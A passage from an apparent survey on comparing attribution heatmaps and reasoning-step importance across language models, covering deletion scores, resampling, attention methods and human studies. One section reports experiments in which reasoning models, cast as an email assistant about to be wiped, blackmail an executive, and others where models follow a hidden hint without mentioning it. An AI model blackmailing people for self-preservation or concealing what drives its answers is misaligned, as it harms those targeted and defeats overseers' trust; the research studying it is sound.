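| 5, 7 | Sampling, settings, random seeds and error | Equally accurate estimates for each model |
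| 6, 8 | The method's mathematical guarantees, and whether heatmaps change when the model's weights are randomised | The same guarantees and checks on each architecture |
| 9 | A faithfulness score and a stability score | Each model's limits and random score |
| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Failures that affect only some of the models |

Heatmaps from different models can explain different text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps for eight small language models, each explaining the model's own response. One prompt asked what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. With one method of choosing tokens, GPT-Neo responded with several blank spaces, so its heatmap shows which words of the question led to blanks. That heatmap can't be compared with one that explains a sentence another model wrote.

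Explaining one shared answer in every model avoids this, but the models may give that answer very different probabilities. If one model gives it 0.90 and another gives it 0.05, the probability can fall by at most 0.90 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Log probabilities remove that ceiling, but they emphasise changes among very small numbers. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 counts as 2.3 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.009 counts as 4.6, although the probability drops by similar amounts, about 0.81 and 0.89. Researchers could restrict the test to prompts on which all the models agree, but those prompts are likely to be easier. Reporting results for both the models' own answers and a shared answer would show whether the conclusion depends on which answer is explained.

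Shilpika and colleagues found that a word tended to get a lower score when a tokeniser had split it. For example, GPT-Neo splits "Sentence" into two tokens, and the word scored lower there than in models that keep it whole. Tokenisation also affects the deletion step. Tropeano and colleagues removed the top 10% to 50% of tokens from prompts for models whose vocabularies range from 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens, so the same percentage could remove different amounts of text. If whole words or sentences were removed instead, models whose heatmaps agreed would receive the same altered prompts.

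Deletion scores are also comparable only if the same number of units is removed. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) removes one to five tokens from short passages but 1% to 5% of the tokens from long ones. This is a sensible way to save computation, but scores from the two groups can't be compared, even within one model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares types of explanation more strictly, removing the same number of tokens for every type and adding a baseline that removes that number at random.

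Edin and colleagues replaced words with BERT's mask token, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so there they used its end-of-sequence token. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were close, as if the order in which words were replaced hardly mattered. They suspect that an end-of-sequence token in the middle of a sentence disrupts GPT-2's predictions even when it replaces an unimportant word. Normalisation doesn't correct for this, because the search for the lowest and highest possible scores uses the same token.

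Using the same replacement in every model does not make deletion scores comparable if one model has seen it in training and another has not. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) similarly notes that results on medical images can depend on the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal. One check is to repeat the test with another replacement, as *Jacobian Scopes* does with padding tokens that preserve the length of the text. If the ranking of models changes with the replacement, it is weak evidence about the models themselves.

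**Method settings.** LIME needs more altered prompts for a model whose output varies more, so using the same number for every model does not give equally accurate estimates. It is fairer to keep sampling until each model's scores settle, and to report how much they vary between random seeds. Researchers should tune any adjustable settings, such as which layers a method uses, by the same procedure for every model and on separate data. Methods that trace relevance through a network are harder to compare, because the versions for Mamba and Llama can measure different things even when every setting matches.

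**The limits.** A comparison should report each model's raw score, its upper and lower limits, the beam size, and the score of random heatmaps. With these numbers, a reader can also calculate how far a heatmap gets from chance to the best possible order:

(score − random score) / (upper limit − random score)

This sets the comprehensiveness score of a random heatmap to 0 and that of the best possible heatmap to 1 for all four toy models, including the OR and AND models.

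Any such ratio becomes unstable when the limits are close together. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example from research on circuits, small parts of a network that researchers test in isolation. The standard circuit score divides by the gap between the full model's performance on a question and on an altered version. In one case that gap was only 0.12, and the circuit scored 2.15 on a scale where 1 means matching the full model. Deletion limits can be just as close, because a model that learned an answer in training may give nearly the same output whatever is removed from the prompt. With limits of 0.10 and 0.12, a change of 0.01 in the raw score moves the normalised score by 0.5. A study can reasonably exclude such prompts, but only if it reports how many it excluded for each model.

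Comparing architectures also requires several trained copies of each, similar in size and trained on the same data, to find out whether the gap between architectures is larger than the gap between copies. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random starting weights, because small differences in weights can shift the limits.

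## Checking heatmaps by intervening on reasoning steps

Deletion tests can mislead on a long reasoning trace because later sentences often repeat information from earlier ones. Suppose a model solves the pens problem with the trace "3 × 4 = 12. So Ann has 12 pens. 12 − 2 = 10." Deleting the first sentence would hardly change the probability of the answer "10", since the other two both contain the 12. The test would score the multiplication as unimportant, although the model might never have reached 12 without it.

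Researchers can instead cut the trace off just before a sentence and have the model generate the rest again, which is called a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so researchers compare the answers from many rollouts. Regenerating the rest replaces the sentences that followed the removed one, but the model may still write the removed sentence again a few lines later.

### Counterfactual importance

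In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each chosen problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

For every sentence, they generated 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

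importance = Σ p(a) · ln[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Among rollouts without the sentence, p(a) is the share that end in answer *a*, and q(a) is the same share among rollouts with the sentence. The importance is 0 if p and q are the same distribution.

Some rollouts generated without the sentence start with a new sentence that means the same thing, so they show little about the original's importance. Bogdan and colleagues embed both sentences and keep only the rollouts where the similarity between the embeddings is below 0.8.

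The table gives invented answer frequencies for a trace that begins "First find the total number of pens." In some rollouts, the model adds 3 and 4 by mistake and answers "5".

| Rollouts | Number | Answer "10" | Answer "5" | KL divergence from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Sentence regenerated | 100 | 65 | 35 | 0.23 |
| Regenerated with a different meaning | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.75 |

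The counterfactual importance is 0.75. Without the filter it would be only 0.23, because half of the rollouts restored the plan immediately.

Sentences that state a plan, or express doubt and return to earlier work, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. Calculations rank highest in an older test, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. A calculation can change that answer a lot even if an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

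Bogdan and colleagues describe a problem that shows the difference. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits, which would give 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share of correct rollouts rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer does not detect this improvement, because the model has not yet carried out the new plan.

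Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained to imitate R1, and again found that planning and doubt mattered more than calculation. They warn that the measure is unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts start with a different sentence. This happens most often with calculations, where the preceding text largely determines the next sentence.

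### Agreement with attention

Bogdan and colleagues also made two heatmaps from the Qwen model's attention. To check the heatmaps, they used rollouts to measure how much each sentence raises or lowers the probability of a given later sentence. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

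One heatmap uses "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. It scores each sentence by the average attention it gets through these heads from sentences at least four places later. Receiver heads seem to matter for reasoning. When Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% if they targeted receiver heads and to 37.3% if they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the difference between the two was too small to be conclusive.

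The other heatmap, attention suppression, comes from an intervention that blocks all attention to one sentence. The heatmap shows how far the model's predictions then shift in each later sentence.

| Attention heatmap | What it was compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | Each sentence's average effect on distant later sentences | 0.22 |
| Attention suppression | Effects between all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
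| Attention suppression | Effects between sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because rollouts are noisy and include indirect effects, while suppression isolates direct ones. Suppression correlated positively with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is real. But a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. A reader who picked the darkest sentence in an attention heatmap could easily miss the one that most affected the rest of the trace.

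Bogdan and colleagues note weaknesses in both heatmaps. A sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score, and suppression makes the model process unfamiliar input. They also found that in Qwen, receiver heads were more common in late layers and concentrated their attention more than those in the version without reasoning training, but they saw neither pattern in Llama.

### Steps that come back

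Filtering out rollouts that restore a sentence immediately does not stop the model from restating it later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Branches* with a measure called resilience. They regenerate the trace from a sentence, look for the closest match anywhere in the new text, and regenerate again from that match, repeating until the idea no longer appears. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes.

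They also compute counterfactual importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never reappears, and call the result counterfactual++ importance. In the pens example, suppose the plan to find the total reappeared in 30 of the 50 filtered rollouts. If 18 of the other 20 ended in "5" and 2 in "10", the importance would rise from 0.75 to 1.76.

Macar and colleagues tested four larger reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

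Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also close to zero, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher. All kinds of sentence had scored about equally on the original measure, which didn't account for restatements. Macar and colleagues caution that this isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation, because a motive could affect a model's internal state without appearing in the text.

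Another weakness of counterfactual++ importance is that it selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. A rollout that goes wrong early may omit the plan and also give a wrong answer, even though the missing plan didn't cause the wrong answer. This selection could account for part of the rise from 0.75 to 1.76 in the pens example.

*Thought Branches* also casts doubt on tests that edit a trace by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into the blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When the model generated sentences expressing the same kinds of ideas at that point in the trace, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Judging by the text immediately around the insertion, the model ignored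 11% of the sentences it generated at that point and 25% to 28% of the others. A weak response to an edit may therefore mean only that the edit didn't fit the context.

An influence can also be spread across so many sentences that a heatmap doesn't show it clearly. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled Qwen-14B model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. They collected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 rollouts. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually with no sudden jump. A heatmap that divides every score by the largest would still give one of these sentences the deepest colour.

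### Cheaper heatmaps of a trace

Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout averages half the length of the original traces, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens to score one trace.

Following attention back from the answer over several steps, or hops, takes much less compute. The web tool *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, then adds up routes through the trace much as CAGE does. CAGE combines routes of every length, while the tool uses only routes with a chosen number of hops.

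The number of hops can change the heatmap completely. In a decoder-only transformer, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. As the number of hops grows, the first token holds a growing share of the total weight, regardless of the trace's content.

The tool displays these scores beside the resampling scores for the same traces, but it gives no figure for how well the two agree. The closest measured result is the correlation of 0.22 for receiver-head scores, which are a different kind of attention score.

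AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps the original trace and generates nothing new. It asks how much each earlier unit, such as a sentence, contributed to the average log probability of the tokens in one particular later unit, exactly as the model wrote it. Resampling instead measures what the model would have written without the sentence. AttriCoT works in three steps:

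1. It removes each unit of the prompt and trace in turn.
2. It runs the model on the altered text and records the log probability of every later unit.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts these log probabilities from which units are present. The coefficients are the scores.

When AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and doesn't penalize large coefficients, its fitted scores equal the drops in log probability, as in occlusion. It therefore shares occlusion's problem with repeated information. A version that uses more compute also removes random pairs of units, but a linear model can't represent cases where either of two sentences is enough. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the extra removals improved the results by less than 1%.

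Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed the highest-scored preceding units, up to 20% of them, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log probability. The table shows the results on GSM8K, where higher scores are better. "DS" marks models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces. The masking scores come from an adaptation of attention suppression.

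| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Masking, KL divergence | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Masking, logarithm of KL divergence | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B to rank the units | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Across five datasets, AttriCoT beat the better version of masking in 19 of 20 cases, although some gaps were tiny. Part of its lead may come from the test, which, like AttriCoT, removes units and measures log probability. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

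The table also shows that these areas can't rank the models, because the order depends on the method used. Qwen3-8B scores higher than DS-Qwen3-8B with ordinary masking but lower when the masking scores are averaged as logarithms, even though neither the models nor their traces changed. DS-Llama-8B comes first with AttriCoT, while DS-Qwen-14B comes first when GPT-OSS-120B ranks the units. The order also depends on the dataset. On the logic puzzles, AttriCoT scored 347.6 for DS-Qwen-14B and 277.1 for DS-Llama-8B, the reverse of their order on GSM8K.

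### Reasoning-crucial tokens in three models

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) claim to have found a pattern that holds across architectures. They studied distilled versions of Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B on 200 problems from each of four areas.

They look for tokens at which the model's final-layer state has an unusually strong statistical relationship with the correct answer, and call these peaks reasoning-crucial tokens. Separately, they identify "deep" tokens, for which the model's prediction settles only in the last 15% or so of its layers. Their main claim is that peaks are nearly always deep tokens. They don't remove or change any of these tokens, so their results can't show that the answer depends on them.

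| Measure | Area | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one peak | Mathematics | 63.0% | 35.0% | 96.5% |
| | Code | 79.5% | 54.0% | 87.0% |
| | Logic | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| | Common sense | 1.5% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Share of peaks that are deep tokens | Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| | Code | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| | Logic | none | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| | Common sense | too few | 0.91 | 0.78 |
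| Stability over three runs | Mathematics | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Deep tokens make up 46% to 76% of the text, so randomly chosen tokens would overlap with them about that often. An overlap of 0.94 is well above chance, but Llama's 0.63 on code may not be. Yauw and colleagues emphasise that the overlap in mathematics is almost the same for Qwen-14B and Llama-8B. In the other three areas, it is clearly lower for Llama.

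Stability is the Jaccard index of the peak tokens from three runs on the same problem. A value of 0.09 means that about one peak token in eleven appears in all three runs. Some variation is natural because the model writes a different trace each time. But the peaks that recurred most often were tokens that usually open a trace, such as "Okay" for Qwen-14B and a line break for Llama-8B. These probably reflect the model's writing habits more than how it solves a problem.

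The number of peaks also depends heavily on the width chosen for the function that compares internal states. For Qwen-7B on logic problems, peaks appear in 41.5% of problems at a width of 10, in none at 50, and in 60.5% at 200. Yauw and colleagues used a width of 50 for both Qwen models and a different rule for Llama. They acknowledge in an appendix that this makes the detection rates "not directly comparable across architectures". They also limited Qwen-7B to 512 tokens per answer but allowed the other two models 4,096.

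Another of their claims conflicts with their own counts. They call a problem "genuine" if the model solves it in all three runs and the runs share at least one peak, and "lucky" if the model solves it at least once but the runs share no peak. They report that genuine problems have fewer peaks than lucky ones. But Qwen-14B solved 188 of the 200 mathematics problems in all three runs and the other 12 in none, so it solved all 120 lucky problems every time. On 106 problems, no run had any peaks. At most 12 of these were unsolved, so at least 94 were lucky. Every genuine problem has at least one peak in each run, so if the comparison uses the same runs, genuine problems should have more peaks, and the reported direction is probably reversed.

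Even with consistent measurements, three models would be weak evidence for a claim about architectures in general. All three are decoder-only transformers, and two share the Qwen design. All three were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so a pattern they share could come from that training. The same objection applies to the finding that planning matters more than calculation in both Qwen-14B and Llama-8B.

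### What can be compared between models

Changes in answer probability have the same unit in every model, unlike raw attribution scores, but they can have different causes. Suppose two models both rely on a plan to find the total number of pens. Model A always restates the plan when resampling removes it, so its answer probability changes by only 0.05. Model B never restates it, and its answer probability changes by 0.40. The plan looks eight times as important in model B, but the models actually differ in whether they restate it. Reporting resilience alongside importance would show this difference.

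Models also differ in how much their answers vary, and resampling can't detect a step's importance if the model gives the same answer every time. Bogdan and colleagues selected problems of medium difficulty for Qwen-14B and reused them for Llama-8B, but they may be easier or harder for that model. Choosing separate problems for each model would make their success rates similar, but the difference in problems would then be a confound. In a revised abstract, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues report that the links between sentences can help predict a problem's difficulty, so a difference between models may partly reflect how hard the problems are for each one.

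When KL divergence is used to measure a sentence's effect, even a sentence with no effect usually scores slightly above zero, because two samples of answers differ by chance. This excess grows with the number of different answers a model gives and shrinks with the number of rollouts. Researchers could estimate it for each model by splitting rollouts from the same starting point into two groups and comparing their answers.

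Giving every model the same trace would remove differences in wording, but a trace from one model is text the others did not write. Macar and colleagues' insertions suggest that models often respond weakly to such text. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, avoided this problem for simple arithmetic by showing nine models three worked examples. All nine then solved problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" in the same fixed format with almost perfect accuracy.

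Kudo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the value of each variable from a model's internal states. The equation in the trace at which the classifiers could first reliably read B was the same in all nine models, and so was the equation for A. Comparing models this way is much fairer than comparing free-form traces, because the steps correspond exactly. They also replaced internal states in Qwen2.5-7B with states from another problem. After the model had written its trace, replacing states in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing states in the question could not. The fixed format makes this precision possible, but it leaves out the planning and backtracking that mattered most in Bogdan and colleagues' longer traces.

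For free-form traces, comparing patterns within each model is safer than comparing raw scores. For example, planning sentences can matter more than calculations in two models even if every score in one is twice as large as in the other. Wei and colleagues similarly use the ratio of the prompt's average influence to that of all earlier text. In most of their models and datasets, this ratio starts high, falls, and rises again in the middle or later part of the trace. They suggest that models return to the question to check an answer, but they haven't yet tested this explanation.

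Resampling would also work on Mamba, but receiver heads and attention suppression require attention. These experiments used only transformers, so they provide no evidence about how the importance of reasoning steps differs in other architectures.

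## Tests of whether heatmaps help people

The tests described so far compare a heatmap with a reference marking or with the model's behaviour. They don't show whether the heatmap helps people understand the model. To find out, researchers test whether explanations make the model more simulatable, meaning easier for people to predict. People predict the model's output first without explanations and then with them, and the explanations' score is the gain in correct predictions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

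### An early test with film reviews

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's output and predict what the model will do with an edited version.

In the forward test, people never saw an explanation of the item they had to predict, because some explanations reveal the answer. Both tests contained as many wrong model predictions as right ones. The text model, an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, was right 81% of the time. A person who judged every review correctly would therefore have predicted its output 81% of the time on an ordinary sample, but only 50% of the time on the balanced one.

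Thirty-two students gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and tables of personal data. A second network predicted income from the tables. For LIME, one of the five methods, the students saw a list of five words or table entries with their weights.

| Data | Correct without explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Tables | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

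None of the five methods clearly helped with film reviews, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect. The students also made their second set of predictions after seeing the same material again, so practice could explain part of any gain.

One film review shows how LIME could fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it as negative after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04, so its explanation gave no reason to expect the change.

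For film reviews, the students rated LIME highest of the five methods, at 4.8 out of 7, although it barely improved their predictions. Across methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that a higher rating went with a more accurate prediction.

### How readers misjudge the colours

People may also misread a heatmap before they try to use it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 coloured sentences and asked how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any consistent pattern in the ratings that they didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

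Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but it was not the only one:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because readers considered them important themselves.
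- **Other words' colours.** A word got a lower rating when more of its neighbours were darker, even if its own colour was the same.
- **Order.** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

One participant rated a full stop highlighted in red only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. If the model had relied on that full stop, a faithful heatmap would have failed to convince this participant.

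The word-length effect appeared again in a German study and in one that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the effects, including those of word length and order, on Wikipedia texts.

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to correct these biases. The first drew bar charts above the words, which removed the effect of word length because every word had the same drawing area. The second used the earlier ratings to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened them to compensate. This removed the effect of order but introduced a different word-length bias. Most of the other biases remained with both methods.

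These biases can distort comparisons between models. If one model relies on short words and another on long ones, readers could underestimate the importance of the first model's words even when both heatmaps are accurate. If a study always showed one model's heatmaps first, its results would mix the effect of order with any difference between the models.

### Clinicians and chest X-rays

People usually want to know whether to accept a model's answer. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help with this decision in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant examined 80 chest X-rays, each with a finding, such as pneumonia, suggested by an AI system, and judged whether the finding was present. They saw 20 cases under each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap of the image, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose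 the cases so that the AI was right in 70% of them. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the cases, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI and its explanation were right.

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Written explanations seem to have made participants too willing to agree with the AI.

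When the AI was right but the heatmap was poor, or the AI was wrong but the heatmap looked good, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When explanation and advice were both good or both poor, combining a heatmap with text improved accuracy over no explanation. The paper gives this gain as 4.3 points in one part and 6.3 in another.

A poor heatmap, meaning one that is clinically wrong rather than unfaithful to the model, could therefore be useful if it helped people notice a wrong answer. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, better decisions do not prove that a heatmap is faithful.

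Participants' preferences were again a poor indicator of how much the explanations helped. They ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

### Highlights on language models' answers

More recent studies show people highlighted text from large language models, but the colours don't always represent influence on the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a darker red means the model gave a word a lower probability. This might help users check an answer, but it would not show which parts of the prompt the answer depended on.

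In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark key facts in a question and then mark the same facts in their reasoning. The models generate these highlights themselves, so the marked facts may not have influenced their answers. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to mathematics and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw responses with the highlights removed.

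| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made users faster but much worse at detecting errors. If the groups were about equal in size and the paper's error ranges are standard deviations across users, each difference has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The 17.4-point loss is then probably not due to chance, but the 5.7-point gain easily could be.

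Taken at face value, these figures mean that the same highlights could help users of one model and harm users of another. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the overall change in correct judgements would be 0.9 × 5.7 − 0.1 × 17.4 = +3.4 points. For one that is right 60% of the time, it would be −3.5 points. The gains and losses would cancel out for a model that is right about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues pooled answers from several models, so they did not test this directly.

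Reasoning traces can affect trust in a similar way without any colouring. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating these traces as a model's thoughts, reports an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which users could not check the answers themselves. Showing them a trace or its summary made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

Displays other than heatmaps may be better for finding errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), users identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, disliked word highlighting, and one asked for a short note explaining why the highlighted words were relevant.

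### Whether more accurate heatmaps help more

If heatmap accuracy matters to people, they should predict a model's outputs better when its heatmaps are more accurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. The AI put a line in class A if it had a short peak and in class B if it had a short valley. Other bumps of similar size hid the peak or valley, so people needed the heatmap to find it.

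Each participant saw heatmaps that overlapped the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials, they predicted the AI's choice for 20 new lines, where guessing would score 50%. They then described the rule in their own words.

| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
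| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions were significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% accurate than with those that were 85% accurate, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Many participants performed close to chance even with perfect heatmaps. The experiment used lines instead of text and did not involve a real model, so these thresholds may not apply to language models.

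Evidence about real attribution methods comes mostly from image studies. Baer and colleagues review three, none of which found that accuracy scores reliably identified the most helpful method. In one, more accurate heatmaps went with worse participants' predictions on some datasets. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also calls faithfulness measures, including deletion scores, "poor predictors" of how useful image heatmaps are. However, attribution methods differ in how complicated their heatmaps look, which could hide a benefit of accuracy.

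For generated text, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) found that people's judgements mostly agreed with its automated scores. It asked people how well an explanation seemed to account for the model's output, but did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour. The students' ratings of LIME show how much those two results can differ.

### Comparing models by prediction gain

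A gain in correct predictions is measured in the same unit for every model, but its size depends on how predictable each model was without the heatmap, as these invented results show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without heatmaps | 60% | 90% |
| Correct predictions with heatmaps | 75% | 96% |
| Gain | 15 points | 6 points |
| Share of errors removed | 38% | 60% |

Model A's heatmaps add more points, but model B's remove a larger share of the errors. Even perfect heatmaps could add only 10 points for model B. Its high starting score may simply mean that it usually gives the right answer and that people know the right answer too.

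Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of people to predict a classifier's outputs. Given only a description of the task, the models often predicted more than 70% of the outputs, apparently by solving the task themselves. Explanations, including LIME's, improved their predictions little. The clearest gains came on the difficult task of telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

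Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. This makes people's accuracy before they see explanations more similar across models, though it may require different questions for each model. A study could also report results on a shared set of questions, along with people's accuracy before and after they see the explanations.

A study comparing how much heatmaps help people with two different models would also need many participants. Hase and Bansal's estimate for LIME on film reviews had a margin of error of 9.6 points. If two models were measured separately with that precision, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 13.6 points.

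*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest to comparing models this way. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to the first question and had it predict the model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. They turned attribution scores into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

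| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution result rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Llama's gain is the largest with whole sentences and the smallest with rewritten explanations, though the models differ by fewer than ten questions in the rewritten row. The size of the highlighted unit mattered much more than the choice of model. Testing only word-level heatmaps, the most familiar kind, would have made every model look almost impossible to explain.

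Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. The same swap would be a useful check on heatmaps. If people predict model B as well from model A's heatmaps as from model B's own, the gain is weak evidence that the heatmaps explain model B in particular.

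None of these studies compares architectures by how well heatmaps help people predict a model's behavior. Hong and Roth's three models are all decoder-only transformers, and another language model made the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human users but tests explanations that models write about themselves, not heatmaps.
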